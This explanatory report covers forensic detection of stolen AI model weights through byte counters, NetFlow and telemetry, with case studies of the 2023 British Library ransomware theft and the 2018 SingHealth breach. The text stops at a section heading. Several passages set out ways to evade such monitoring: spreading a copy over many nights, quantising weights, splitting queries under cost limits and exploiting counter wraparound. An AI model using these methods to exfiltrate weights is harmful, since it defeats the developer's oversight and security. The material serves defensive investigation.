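# Performance monitoring data as evidence that AI model weights were copied

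## Performance counters and what a copy of model weights does to them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and the developer stores them as files. *Mistral Large 4*, a 2026 German-language news report from news.at, explains that anyone who has the files can run the model on their own servers instead of going through the developer's cloud. Some companies publish their weights for download. Others keep them secret and sell access to the running model, so stealing the files amounts to stealing their product.

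Copying model weights leaves the original files in place and the model working, so the theft can be detected only through a record of the copying or the thief's later behaviour. Data centres keep security logs to detect such thefts. These logs record individual events such as logins and file accesses, but an intruder who has taken full control of a machine can often delete the logs on it. Data centres also keep performance counters, which are running totals of the bytes that have crossed each network port or left each disk. Engineers use them to plan capacity and find faults rather than to catch thieves, but the weights of a leading model fill a very large file, and moving it increases these totals.

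### Events and totals

ENISA's *Introduction to Network Forensics* (2019), a training handbook from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, includes a sample line from the Linux audit log. The line records the time to the millisecond, the user number (1000), the program that ran (su, which switches a session to another account), the account requested (root, the administrator with unlimited rights) and the result (success). An investigator can read who did what almost directly from this line.

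A counter is a single number. The standard one for data arriving at a network port is ifHCInOctets, which Observium's *ifHCInOctets*, a reference page from a network monitoring project, defines as "the total number of octets received on the interface, including framing characters". An octet is a byte, and the framing characters are the addresses and checksums wrapped round each packet of data. A second counter, ifHCOutOctets, totals the bytes that the port sends. *The Interfaces Group MIB* (McCloghrie and Kastenholz, 2000) defines both for the whole internet, so switches from different manufacturers count in the same way. Neither counter records a user, file name or destination, so a thief who copies a set of weights increases the total by the same amount as a researcher who downloads the same set for an experiment.

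So a counter is much the poorer record, and it becomes interesting mainly when the logs fail. ENISA describes several ways in which they do. The logging system on many Linux machines can detect tampering through an internal signing mechanism, but an attacker with root rights can still delete entries or the whole log. Tools for altering the Unix files that hold login histories are publicly available. Windows locks its event log files, yet an attacker can delete or overwrite them through the system's own logging interface. The entry that would have named the weights file may also never have existed. Linux can log every opening of every file, but ENISA warns that this slows the machine and fills its disks, and that in practice administrators set up the audit log only where some regulation requires it. (A developer guarding secret weights has more reason than most to pay that cost.)

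Counter readings tend to survive such deletions because they are saved on another machine. The switch or disk server holds only the current total. A separate monitoring server requests that total at a fixed polling interval, often five minutes, usually through the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), and saves each reading with its time in a time-series database. Wiping the original machine does not delete those saved readings. This difference from logs is partly a matter of habit, since Linux logging software can also forward its messages to another machine. A developer that forwards all its logs to a well-defended server has less need of counters.

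### Two readings make a rate

One reading on its own means very little, because the total has been growing since the device last started. Two readings give the traffic between them. Suppose that a port's outbound counter stands at 8,400.0 GB at 02:00 and at 8,437.5 GB at 02:05. Then

(8,437.5 GB − 8,400.0 GB) / 300 seconds = 0.125 GB per second,

which is one gigabit per second. Monitoring software repeats this subtraction for every pair of neighbouring readings and draws the results as a graph.

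Because the device keeps a running total and does not calculate rates itself, a missed hour of readings loses only the timing of the traffic. The next reading still includes every byte from that hour. A restart is the exception, since any bytes that passed between the last reading and the restart drop out of the record. According to Observium's page, the total can jump when the device's management system re-initialises, and a companion value marks when such a break occurred.

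ifHCInOctets is the 64-bit successor to a 32-bit counter that wrapped back to zero after about 4.3 GB. At one gigabit per second that takes 34 seconds, so somebody reading the old counter every five minutes could miss eight wraps between readings. On a 100-gigabit-per-second port running at full speed, the 64-bit counter takes more than 46 years to wrap.

Counter readings cannot show how traffic varied within a polling interval. The 37.5 GB above could have left at a steady gigabit per second, or at ten gigabits per second for half a minute followed by no traffic, and the readings would be identical.

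### How many bytes a set of weights takes up

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) multiplied by the bytes that each one occupies. Developers of secret models rarely publish either figure, but open-weight releases give a good idea of the scale. Xiaomi lists 1.02 trillion parameters for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model whose weights it released in 2026, and vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a set of instructions for running the model, notes that the weights come in FP8, a format of eight bits or one byte per number. So

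1.02 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1.02 trillion bytes, or about 1 TB.

Xiaomi describes the format as mixed, which suggests that some of the numbers take more than a byte and that the actual files are a little larger. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for training, the model would take about 2 TB. Xiaomi also lists 42 billion "active" parameters, which is how many the model uses for each piece of text. The model uses different parameters for different pieces, so a thief who wanted a working copy would need all 1.02 trillion.

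The thief does not have to send the weights at full precision, however. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, one user's page of converted copies of another trillion-parameter model, lists a version of about 584 GB at an average of 4.5 bits per weight and one of about 235 GB at 1.8 bits. The labels on such files are only a rough guide to their size. Mistral Large 4, which also has about a trillion parameters, should take up 500 GB at four bits, but Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives about 610 GB, presumably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. He adds that no public measurement shows how much quality the most heavily compressed versions lose.

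An investigator who looks for a one-terabyte bump on a graph could therefore miss a stolen copy a quarter of that size. For a trillion-parameter model, the investigator should probably treat anything from about 0.2 TB to 2 TB as a candidate. Duration varies even more. At one gigabit per second, copying 1.02 TB takes two and a quarter hours and spans about 27 five-minute readings. At ten gigabits per second, it takes under 14 minutes and appears in only three or four readings.

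### The path of a copy

Stolen weights pass through several devices that count bytes on their way from the developer's storage to the thief's own machine. The thief first has a machine read the files from storage, and the data cross the internal network to reach it. The thief may save the data there. Security specialists call this staging, which means gathering stolen data in one place inside the victim's network before sending them out. Finally, the data leave through the internet link. This last step is the exfiltration itself. Network engineers call any traffic that leaves a network egress, whether or not it is legitimate.

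| Stage | Counter that rises | What a full copy of MiMo-V2.5-Pro adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from storage | Bytes read, on the storage servers and their disks | 1.02 TB, divided among all the servers that hold pieces of the files |
| Crossing the internal network | Bytes in and bytes out, on every switch port along the way | About 1.06 TB at each port, with ordinary packet sizes |
| Staging, if the thief does it | Bytes written, on the staging machine's disks | Up to 1.02 TB, or less after compression |
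| Leaving the network | Bytes out, on the port that faces the internet provider | About 1.06 TB, or less after compression |

The network port figures exceed the size of the files because they include packet framing. An ordinary full-sized packet is 1,518 bytes long and carries about 1,460 bytes of the file, so the framing adds about four per cent.

A copy can escape any one of these counters. A storage server that already holds the files in memory can send them without reading its disks, so only its network traffic rises. A thief who streams the data out without staging it adds nothing to the staging machine's disk counters, and one who carries the weights out on a portable drive adds no traffic to the internet link. Staging and compressing the files produces two separate bumps of different sizes, perhaps days apart, which an investigator has to recognize as one event. Escaping every counter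 at once is much harder, because the files have to leave storage somehow.

### Signal and noise

Whether anyone could pick the copy out of a graph depends on what else the counter was totalling at the time. Each counter has a baseline, meaning its ordinary level and variation for a given hour, day or workload. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the copy with the variation:

SNR = B / σ

Here B is the number of bytes that the copy adds to the counter over some period, and σ is the standard deviation of the counter's ordinary total over periods of the same length. Take an invented internet link that sends 20 TB on an average night, with a standard deviation of 0.25 TB, and a thief who sends 1 TB in a single night:

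1 TB / 0.25 TB = 4.

An increase of four standard deviations would stand out on most graphs. If the standard deviation of the nightly total were 5 TB instead, the copy would add only 0.2 standard deviations and nobody would notice it. The 20 TB average doesn't affect this ratio, so a copy can be visible on a busy link with steady traffic but go unnoticed on a quieter link with more erratic traffic.

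A thief can lower the ratio by copying slowly. Spread over 16 nights, the same terabyte adds 62.5 GB a night, for a nightly ratio of 0.25. An investigator who suspects this can add the 16 nights together, but the random variation accumulates too. If the nights vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is √16 = 4 times that of one night, or 1 TB, so the ratio for the whole period is 1. In general, a copy of B bytes spread over n periods has a combined ratio of B / (σ√n). Real traffic usually also drifts, which makes a copy harder to detect than this formula implies. Growth in the number of customers over 16 days could easily hide a terabyte.

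The ratio of copied data to normal traffic also changes along the path, even though the amount copied stays the same. A terabyte may be hard to notice among the reads of a storage system that serves thousands of computers, then stand out on the network port of the idle machine where the thief staged it.

### Where forensic guidance places such data

ENISA sorts network evidence into four types. Full content data are exact copies of all traffic. According to ENISA, keeping everything is impossible for lack of storage and illegal in most jurisdictions, and encrypted traffic yields little. Session data record who communicated with whom, when and for how long. Alert data are the warnings that intrusion detection software issues when traffic matches a suspicious pattern, and false alarms are frequent. Statistical data include byte counts, the start and end times of conversations, the most and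 least active machines, and outliers in usage. ENISA considers statistical data useful for detecting anomalies.

In ENISA's classification, port counter readings are statistical data, and they are among the least detailed in that category. ENISA's examples come from tools such as Wireshark, which analyse captured packets and can still distinguish one machine from another, whereas a port counter adds all conversations together. The classification doesn't include disk counters because it covers network evidence.

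Traffic volume alone can be useful evidence when the machines involved are normally quiet. In ENISA's example of session data, an investigator sometimes needs to know only that 700,000 packets passed between two otherwise quiet machines at 02:15 on a Sunday. Those packets would carry about 1 GB at most, while copying MiMo-V2.5-Pro at full size would take about 700 million packets. If the machines were quiet enough, the counters on their two ports would give nearly the same information, but they wouldn't show that the traffic was between those two machines.

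ENISA also explains why investigators value any kind of network data after a serious intrusion. If the attacker has stopped a machine from logging or made it record false entries, "network data may be the only evidence left".

### Four questions for any counter

A counter reading offered as evidence of a copy has to survive four questions.

- Does the copy show? This is a matter of the signal-to-noise ratio at the particular port or disk, over the particular period.
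- Does the record last? The readings have to outlive the time it takes for somebody to start looking. Monitoring databases often delete old readings or replace them with averages over longer periods, and an average over a day can flatten a copy that took 14 minutes.
- Can it be altered? The standard gives monitoring software read-only access to port counters, so nobody can use that channel to set one back. An intruder who controls the device can still restart it, and one who reaches the monitoring server can go after the saved readings themselves.
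- What does it prove? At best, a reading establishes that a certain number of bytes passed a certain point between two times. ENISA notes that network evidence cannot tell an investigator which processes sent or received the data, or what they did with it. The link to the weights has to come from somewhere else, such as a matching rise on the storage servers, a surviving login record or the absence of any scheduled job that would explain the traffic.

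ENISA expects investigators to treat their material as though it might end up in court. It asks for an audit trail complete enough that an independent third party could repeat the analysis and reach the same result. Counter readings suit this fairly well because the arithmetic is simple, provided someone kept the original readings and not just a screenshot of a graph.

### Catching a copy and reconstructing one

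How much each of these questions matters depends on when somebody asks it. To stop a theft under way, an operator needs an alarm that goes off within minutes and a person who responds to it. False alarms are a serious problem at this stage, while how long the readings are kept hardly matters. If a counter's readings followed the bell curve, about one in 740 would exceed the baseline by three standard deviations through chance alone. A port that the monitoring server reads every five minutes produces 105,120 readings a year, so an alarm set at that level would go off falsely about 140 times a year on one port, and a large data centre has thousands of ports. Real traffic has more extremes than the bell curve, so false alarms would be even more frequent. Operators can raise the threshold until the number of alarms is tolerable, but they will then miss smaller or slower copies.

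Somebody reconstructing a theft months later has an easier search, if the readings still exist. ENISA says that every forensic investigation needs a starting point, which can be an alert, an odd log entry, an emailed complaint or abnormal behaviour such as a high processor load. Any of these may supply a date. If the date narrows the search to one weekend, the investigator has 576 five-minute readings per port to look at, and chance would produce on average less than one excess of three standard deviations among them. The investigator can also check whether several counters along the path rose together, which is hard to do for every port at every moment but easy for two days and a handful of machines.

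## The British Library theft of 2023 and the traffic record kept by its internet provider

In October 2023 the ransomware gang Rhysida copied several hundred gigabytes of files from the British Library, the United Kingdom's national library, and then encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. Ransomware gangs demand money to restore victims' access to their systems, to keep stolen files private, or both. The Library did not pay. The case is unusually well documented because the Library wrote a review, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024), partly to help other institutions.

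The gang took staff records and databases, and no AI model was involved. But they also destroyed much of the evidence on the Library's machines, and the review's only measurement of the outgoing data came from Jisc, the Library's internet provider. A developer whose weights were stolen might have to rely on the same kind of record.

### The attack and the discovery

Investigators found traces of an outsider on the Library's network dating from 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October, and signs of movement around it three minutes later. The Library's monitoring system blocked the suspicious activity at 00:21, and the IT Security Manager received an alert at 01:15. The manager extended the block, ran a vulnerability scan, which found nothing, and watched the activity log. At 07:00 the infrastructure team took over. They still had logs at that point and went through them in detail, but saw nothing obviously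 malicious. They reset the blocked account's password and unblocked the account later that day. The Library and its advisers now think the intruder was scouting the network.

At 07:35 on Saturday 28 October, a member of the Technology Team could not get into the network. The Library invoked its crisis plan at 09:15. It alerted Jisc, which found that an unusually large amount of data, 440 GB, had left the Library at 01:30 that morning. The Library gives no date for this finding, but Computer Weekly's *British Library opens up over ransomware attack to help others* seems to place it on the same day.

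According to the British Library, Rhysida and its affiliates delete log files to make their activities hard to trace, and they destroy servers partly for the same reason. The Library does not say which of its own logs it lost. Its advisers couldn't establish with certainty how the gang got in, and the Library attributes this to both the damage to its servers and the gang's efforts to cover its tracks. The earliest unauthorised access that the advisers detected was on a server that contractors and administrators used to log in remotely, which did not require multi-factor authentication.

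There is no independent official account to check the Library's review against. The Library expected the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to publish its own findings, but the ICO announced in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that further investigation would not be the best use of its resources. *Learning lessons from the cyber attack*, the Library's web page introducing the review, describes the review as the Library's own account, adapted from internal investigations. The 440 GB figure therefore rests on one sentence in which the Library reports what Jisc had found.

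### 440 GB of traffic and 600 GB of files

The Library says the gang stole "some 600GB" of files, or just under half a million documents. *The British Library hack is a warning for all academic libraries* (Bowie, 2024) gives 573 GB for the data the gang put up for auction. Jisc's figure is 133 to 160 GB lower, a difference of roughly a quarter. Packet framing widens the gap slightly, because sending 600 GB of files would take about 624 GB of traffic.

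The Library treats the 440 GB as the stolen data without discussing the difference, so any explanation is inference. Compression is perhaps the most likely one. If the gang compressed the files before sending them, the 440 GB of traffic would have held about 423 GB of compressed data, which is about 70 per cent of the files' original size. Old office documents and database copies often shrink further than that, while photographs and newer office formats hardly shrink at all, so 70 per cent is plausible for a mixture.

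The gang may also have sent some of the files at another time. It had been inside the network for about 50 hours by 1.30am on the Saturday. Sending 160 GB in that time would have taken an average of only 7 megabits per second, which Jisc could easily have missed on a connection that carries hundreds. Confusing units would not explain the gap, because the binary gigabyte that some software uses is only about seven per cent larger than the decimal one.

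An investigator who required the traffic to match the files exactly would have rejected the best evidence in the case, and would make the same mistake with model weights that a thief had quantised or compressed.

### Which of Jisc's records held the figure

In its review, the Library does not name the instrument that produced the 440 GB figure. It says only that Jisc monitors data moving across its networks. Jisc runs Janet, the UK's national research and education network (Walker and Chown, 2026, *Janet Update*), and monitors it in several ways.

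*Jisc Monitoring Platforms* (Dunmore, 2018), a presentation to network engineers, describes three systems. Member organisations can use the Netsight website to see the traffic, delays, packet loss and availability of their own connections. Jisc's staff had a separate capacity planning tool, which stored counter readings and graphed them with two free programs, Cacti and RRDtool. Jisc's routers also produced NetFlow records, which list the source and destination of traffic, and Jisc used these mainly to detect and counter threats. Any of the three could probably have yielded the total traffic for one night.

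Netsight and NetFlow provide quite different evidence. According to Jisc's web page *Netsight*, the service stores data for up to three years and lets members export it, so they can work with more than a picture of a graph. In its notice on NetFlow, Jisc compares those records to an itemised phone bill.

| | Netsight | NetFlow |
|---|---|---|
| What Jisc stores | Traffic over time on each connection | Source and destination addresses, with some technical details of the traffic |
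| How long | Up to three years | Typically 90 days, though Jisc may keep some incident data for up to three years |
| Known weaknesses | No addresses | May cover only a sample of the traffic, and can have gaps after faults or configuration changes |

Sampling adds little error to the measurement of a transfer this large. A 440 GB transfer is about 290 million packets of 1,518 bytes each. If a router recorded one packet in every thousand (a hypothetical but ordinary rate), it would record about 290,000 of them, and the random error in the estimated total would be around 0.2 per cent. So sampling error can't explain the missing 160 GB either.

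Worthington and Neller's slides, *The SOC and the NOC at JISC*, appear to date Jisc's first alerts for data exfiltration and its use of NetFlow to hunt for intruders to 2022, though the timeline is hard to read. NetFlow is therefore a reasonable guess for the source of the 440 GB figure, but only a guess. A victim who discovered a theft four months later would probably find the NetFlow records gone and have to rely on the graph.

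### How a router's counters would have recorded the transfer

A traffic graph of the Netsight kind usually starts from SNMP counters. Each router keeps a table of its interfaces, which are its physical ports and any logical connections that run over them. McCloghrie and Kastenholz define the standard table, ifTable, with one numbered row per interface, and an extension, ifXTable, that holds the larger counters. To record the traffic on one port, a monitoring server goes through these steps:

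1. It requests the description in each row, to find out which row belongs to which port. On an example router that Cisco, a maker of network equipment, uses in its list of common questions, row 3 is a port with the name FastEthernet0/0.
2. It requests the byte counter in that row. On Cisco's example router, the ifOutOctets counter in row 3 stood at 765,470,674 bytes.
3. It saves the answer with the time and repeats the request at every polling interval, so that the differences between readings give the rate.

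Data leaving the Library arrive at Jisc, so the same bytes raise an outbound counter on the Library's side of the connection and an inbound counter on Jisc's side. Different organisations may control the equipment that holds the two counters.

Row numbers can change when a router restarts, so row 3 in an old reading may not match row 3 today. McCloghrie and Kastenholz provide a name field that the operator fills in and that survives restarts. They also give each layer of a connection its own row, so the bytes of one transfer can appear in two rows, and an investigator who adds those rows together will count the bytes twice.

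Turning the 440 GB into a rate requires a duration, and the Library gives only the single time of 1.30am. Assume, purely for illustration, that the transfer took one hour:

440 GB × 8 bits per byte / 3,600 seconds = 0.98 gigabits per second.

That is close to the full speed of a gigabit port. If the transfer continued until staff noticed the attack at 07:35, the average would have been only 0.16 gigabits per second. The calculated rate depends on the assumed duration, and the review contains no evidence favouring either one.

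### What a 32-bit counter would have hidden

The ifOutOctets counter is one of the older 32-bit kind, which wraps back to zero after 2³² = 4,294,967,296 bytes. At one gigabit per second, or 125 million bytes per second, that takes

4,294,967,296 / 125,000,000 = 34.4 seconds.

When a reading is lower than the one before it, monitoring software can infer that the counter has wrapped once and add the missing 4.3 GB, but it cannot detect additional wraps. In the one-hour case, 36.67 GB would have passed in each five-minute interval, and the software would have missed eight complete wraps, or 34.36 GB. It would have recorded only the remaining 2.31 GB, showing a rate of about 62 megabits per second instead of 978 and a total of 27.7 GB for the hour. The graph would have omitted 94 per cent of the stolen data, and the rest could have been mistaken for an overnight backup.

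Reading the counter every 30 seconds would solve this at one gigabit per second but not at ten. McCloghrie and Kastenholz also considered counting in blocks of 1,024 bytes, but rejected the idea because the counter on a quiet link would stand still and then jump, making light traffic look like bursts. They chose 64-bit counters instead, which take just under five years to wrap around even at 1,000 gigabits per second.

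Their standard requires 64-bit byte counters on every port faster than 20 megabits per second, but it also requires devices to keep the 32-bit counters for older software. Each 32-bit counter holds the last 32 bits of the 64-bit one, so a badly configured monitoring server can collect plausible numbers from the wrong counter for years. The first version of SNMP cannot carry 64-bit values, and Cisco shows a request for a 64-bit counter failing under version 1 and succeeding under version 2c. Anyone who offers a traffic graph as evidence should first find out which counter it came from, particularly when the graph seems to show that nothing happened.

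### Reading a graph for signs of compromise

Jisc was teaching its members to look for trouble in traffic graphs long before the attack on the Library. Its factsheet of October 2005, *Unusual traffic*, starts from a Netsight graph of one site's connection. Incoming traffic rises in working hours and falls at night and at weekends. Outgoing traffic has no daily pattern, and outgoing packets fill the connection for nearly four days.

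According to the factsheet, most communication consists of a request in one direction and a response in the other, so the lines for the two directions should rise and fall at roughly the same times, even if their sizes differ. When the patterns are completely different, Jisc says, the cause is often a security problem that needs urgent attention. It advises staff to trace the source quickly, usually by having a router report which addresses are sending and receiving the traffic, and to practise this before an emergency.

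Jisc gives no figures for how often an odd traffic pattern turned out to be harmless, so its advice rests on experience rather than a measured error rate. Its list of likely causes is also dated. It includes mail servers relaying spam, file servers that strangers use to swap pirated software, workstations running file-sharing programs, and machines taking part in floods of traffic meant to knock other sites offline. In all of these, an intruder or user exploits the site's computers and bandwidth. The list omits theft of the site's own files, which would raise outbound traffic in much the same way.

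The Library's transfer fits the pattern in the factsheet quite well. Half past one on a Saturday morning is normally quiet, and a machine receiving a large download sends back little except short acknowledgements, so the inbound line on the graph would hardly have moved. A person glancing at the graph might still have missed the transfer. Four days of heavy traffic stand out on a weekly graph, but one hour takes up only 1/168 of its width, or fewer than five pixels on a graph 800 pixels wide.

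Much of the factsheet's method depends on a site having quiet hours. A developer that serves customers around the world from one link may not have any, and would need to know its ordinary ratio of outbound to inbound traffic to tell whether an imbalance was unusual.

### Streaming telemetry as the finer record

Chown and Walker (2025), in *Janet Update*, explain that most monitoring of traffic volumes uses SNMP, typically with five-minute polling. They consider this good for indicating traffic levels, forecasting and planning capacity, but bad for detail. They give the example of a 30-second test with iperf, a program that measures a link by sending as much data as the link can carry.

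*Is it time to consider streaming telemetry?*, an undated Jisc blog post, describes short tests in which engineers sent more than 90 gigabits per second across a new link between Europe and Brazil. A monitoring system that took samples every five minutes might show such a test as only 20 gigabits per second, because the graph averages the burst with the quieter time around it. With no other traffic, a test at 90 gigabits per second would produce that reading if it lasted about 67 seconds.

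Streaming telemetry removes the need for repeated requests. A collector program subscribes once to a set of measurements, and the router or switch sends them as they arise. The collector stores them in a database, which engineers can use to draw nearly live graphs that show changes over a few seconds. Besides byte counts, the data can include how full a port's outgoing queue is and how many packets the port has dropped.

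The extra data from streaming telemetry take up storage, and sending them may put more load on the router. GÉANT, the network that links Europe's national research networks, tested streaming for its monitoring system but launched it with SNMP polling. In 2025 Jisc was running a pilot on its own equipment at a data centre in Slough and considering the method for some of the routers it manages for members. In July 2026 Walker and Chown still listed streaming telemetry as a subject on which Jisc was looking for collaborators. Jisc therefore probably did not have fine-grained readings of the Library's connection in 2023.

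The five-minute interval probably made little difference for a theft like the Library's, since an hour-long transfer covers twelve readings. More frequent readings would have shown when the transfer started and ended to within seconds, and a steady maximum rate in that data might have indicated which port or machine limited the speed.

Streaming matters more on fast links. At 100 gigabits per second, 440 GB takes about 35 seconds to send. If ordinary traffic varies independently from one half-minute to the next, the standard deviation of a five-minute total is √10 times that of a 30-second total. A smaller copy that fits within one 30-second reading therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio √10, or about 3.2, times higher in the 30-second readings than in the five-minute ones. A doubtful bump of 1.5 standard deviations on a five-minute graph would be nearly five standard deviations on a 30-second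 graph.

### What Jisc's figure proved

Jisc's record showed that about 440 GB had left the Library's connection at about 1.30am on 28 October, six hours before anyone noticed the attack. The record did not show what the data was. The Library identified it from other evidence, including the gang's publication of the data in November 2023 and the work of the Library's security advisers.

The advisers concluded that the gang had used three methods. It copied whole sections of the drives belonging to the Finance, Technology and People teams, which made up about 60 per cent of the copied content. It searched for files and folders with words such as "passport" or "confidential" in their names, which accounted for about 40 per cent of the copied documents. It also used the Library's own administration tools to make backup copies of 22 databases. A byte counter could not have distinguished these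 methods from one another or from a legitimate backup to a remote site.

The British Library writes that the 440 GB "can now be equated" with the stolen data. The identification became much stronger once the Library could compare the traffic with the files the gang published. A thief who steals model weights to run them has good reason not to publish them, so the developer would have to link the traffic to the weights some other way, for instance by finding that a machine had read a full checkpoint from storage shortly before the transfer.

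The figure also did not show who had sent the data or where it went. Rhysida itself claimed responsibility for the attack. If Jisc used NetFlow, it would also have had destination addresses, but the Library mentions none in its review. Jisc notes that it cannot link an address to the person using it, and an address may lead only to a rented server.

### Why the record survived

The Rhysida gang had access to the Library's network, but the traffic record was held by Jisc, the Library's internet provider. Jisc had collected it for its own purposes before the Library knew it would be needed. The gang would have had to break into Jisc as well to delete the record, and the Library mentions no sign that it tried.

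The Library also asked for the traffic data while it was still available. If the figure came from NetFlow, the Library had about 90 days to ask. If it came from Netsight, the Library had up to three years, but an hour's transfer would have been harder to see in the older readings if they had been averaged.

### Why nobody acted that night

The Library does not mention any warning from Jisc before the morning of 28 October or explain why there was none, so the reasons have to be inferred from how the monitoring worked.

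Jisc's members consult Netsight when they want to know something. A transfer that fits within a connection's capacity doesn't interrupt the service, so Jisc's round-the-clock network operations staff would have had no fault to repair. The Library's own monitoring software didn't help either. It was modern, but the layout of the Library's old network prevented it from covering everything. The first lesson in the Library's review is to improve network monitoring.

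Jisc could in principle have set alarms on the counter readings. With a threshold of three standard deviations and readings that followed the bell curve, one port would produce about 140 false alarms a year, and the more than 1,500 connections that Netsight covers would together produce nearly 600 a day. Requiring three high readings in a row would cut the total to less than one a year, provided that neighbouring readings were independent. In the one-hour case, this alarm would have sounded after about 15 minutes, when 110 GB had left.

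The alarm would be harder to use in practice than that suggests. Universities and laboratories send large datasets at night because the network is quiet, and backups run then too, so three high readings in a row would be normal for many of them. Jisc can see that a member is sending an unusual amount, but only the member knows whether it meant to, and at 1.30am on a Saturday it may have no staff available to ask.

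Jisc may have had nobody on duty to ask about the transfer. Its *CSIRT* page lists the hours of its computer security incident response team, which works from 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays and is on call until midnight on weekdays and from 09:00 to 17:00 at weekends. Those hours come from a December 2025 copy of the page and may have been different in 2023. If they were the same, the on-call shift ended an hour and a half before the transfer, and the next one began nearly an hour and a half after the Library discovered the attack itself.

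Jisc now sells fuller cover. Its *Security operations centre (SOC)* advertises continuous monitoring that draws on Jisc's view of Janet traffic. According to Worthington and Neller, ordinary membership includes a four-hour response time, ten hours a day, five days a week. A higher tier adds staff who can contain an attack at any hour, with a two-hour response time. A gang that needed only one hour to send 440 GB would still have finished before the two-hour deadline.

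## SingHealth and InfoTrax: thefts noticed through performance and capacity alarms

Nobody received a warning while the British Library's files were being stolen, but alarms went off during thefts from SingHealth, a Singaporean group of public hospitals and clinics, in 2018, and from InfoTrax Systems, a software company in Utah, in 2016. Neither alarm was designed for security. SingHealth's came from software that monitored the load on its database, and InfoTrax's was a warning that a server had run out of disk space.

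Both were threshold alarms, in which software compares the latest reading with a limit and sends someone a message when the reading crosses it. Such an alarm needs no stored history, and the software may not even save the reading that triggered it.

### The queries at SingHealth

The attack on SingHealth lasted from 23 August 2017 to 20 July 2018, according to the official report reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019), a post on a legal blog. The copying took place from 27 June to 4 July 2018, when the intruder ran bulk queries (requests for many records at once) and took the personal details of 1,495,364 patients. In *SingHealth cyber attack COI*, Daud (2018) reported from the public hearings that the intruder also took information on the medicines dispensed to about 160,000 patients, including the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

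The company Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS) ran SingHealth's computers. On 4 July, an IHiS analyst outside the security team saw alerts from a performance monitor set to check database queries. The analyst looked at the queries behind the alerts and found them suspicious. The analyst and other administrators ended the queries that were still running, then blocked further ones, and the copying stopped that day.

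A four-member Committee of Inquiry (COI), chaired by the retired judge Richard Magnus, investigated the theft for the government, according to *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack on Singapore Health* (2019), a notice from what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The committee praised the administrators who had noticed the activity and followed it up on their own initiative, but was much harder on their colleagues. In a statement to Parliament, published by MDDI as *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), the minister S. Iswaran said that some IHiS staff with key security roles had failed to act in time despite clear signs of an attack in progress.

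### How a query-cost rule works

In that statement Iswaran did not mention the performance monitor or the rule that set it off. Rules of this kind generally compare the cost of each query with a limit. The cost may be the query's running time, the processor time it uses, or the number of blocks it reads. (A block is the unit in which a database reads its disk, often 8,192 bytes.)

Take an invented hospital database with 1.5 million patients and 1,000 bytes for each of them, or 1.5 GB in all. When a nurse opens one patient's record, the database looks up its position in an index and reads perhaps four blocks. A request for every patient makes the database read the whole table:

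1.5 billion bytes / 8,192 bytes per block ≈ 183,000 blocks.

This is about 45,000 times the work of the nurse's request. An administrator could set the limit at 100,000 blocks, and no nurse would set off the alarm. The hospital's monthly reports might set it off, though, because they also read most of the table. The administrator would then have to raise the limit or ignore alerts at the end of the month.

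Query cost measures the database's work, which only loosely tracks how much data a query returns. Someone who splits the bulk request into ten, each for a tenth of the patients in index order, reads about 18,000 blocks at a time and copies the same table while staying under the limit. A clerk's search for one patient by a field without an index, such as street name, can read all 183,000 blocks to return a single record. Iswaran said the SingHealth intruder had specifically and repeatedly targeted the prime minister's records. In the invented database, each of those lookups would read only four blocks.

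The timing of the check matters too. Some monitors look only at the queries that are running at the moment of the check. If the disk delivers 200 MB per second, the bulk query takes 7.5 seconds. A monitor that checks once a minute then has a chance of 7.5/60, or 12.5 per cent, of catching it. Over several bulk queries at random moments the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.125)ⁿ,

where n is the number of queries. With ten queries it is about 74 per cent, and with twenty about 93 per cent. An intruder could therefore run a few bulk queries without an alert and then set one off with an identical query.

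### Why the alert came on the eighth day

If a performance monitor only sends alerts, somebody has to read them and end the query to stop a theft. After the attack, IHiS added database activity monitoring to SingHealth's medical record database. The Singapore health ministry's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* says that this tool gives more comprehensive alerts and also blocks queries from unauthorised sources. This suggests that the alerts in use during the theft covered less and that the system did not block such queries automatically.

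The reason no alert led to action between 27 June and 3 July can only be inferred. The first queries may have been small enough to stay under the limit, or the monitor may have checked at the wrong moments. Staff may also have received alerts and assumed the database was just slow, which is what a performance alert normally means. A lower limit would help only if the early queries had been small enough to stay under the existing one, and it would make matters worse if staff were already ignoring alerts.

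If the intruder copied records at an even pace, they took the records of about 187,000 patients on each of the eight days, and a block at the end of the first day would have protected about 1.3 million patients.

Byte counters on the network probably would not have revealed the theft. A name, identity number, address and date of birth take up perhaps 200 bytes, so the personal details of all 1,495,364 patients come to about 0.3 GB. Even if all of it had crossed a gigabit port within one five-minute interval, the port's average traffic would have risen by only 8 megabits per second. The monitor checked database reads, and the database had to read a great deal to produce this small file.

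Model weights reverse these proportions. They are files that a computer can read from beginning to end without any search, so copying them involves no database query, and a query-cost rule would never apply. The nearest equivalent would be a limit on how much one user or machine reads from storage, set above the amounts that researchers read in their ordinary work.

### Five days from the alert to management

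IHiS's senior management heard of the attack only on 9 and 10 July, five and six days after the administrators had blocked the queries. One reason, according to Daud's article, is that a senior manager did not sound the alarm because he did not want more work. Daud also reports that there was no written protocol, and concludes from the hearings that even well-secured systems depend on human judgement.

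The intruder took no more patient records during those days, but the delay still mattered because the intruder was inside the network and, according to Iswaran, came back after being detected. Someone treating the alert purely as a performance problem would have considered it resolved on 4 July, when the heavy queries ended and the database returned to normal. MOH says IHiS has since set clearer reporting channels and criteria for escalation.

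An operations alarm usually goes to people whose job is to restore service. They may know the database better than anyone on the security team, which is probably why the analyst recognised the queries as odd. But they then have to pass the evidence of an intruder to the security team, and at IHiS this took far longer than recognising the queries.

### Who called the attackers state-linked

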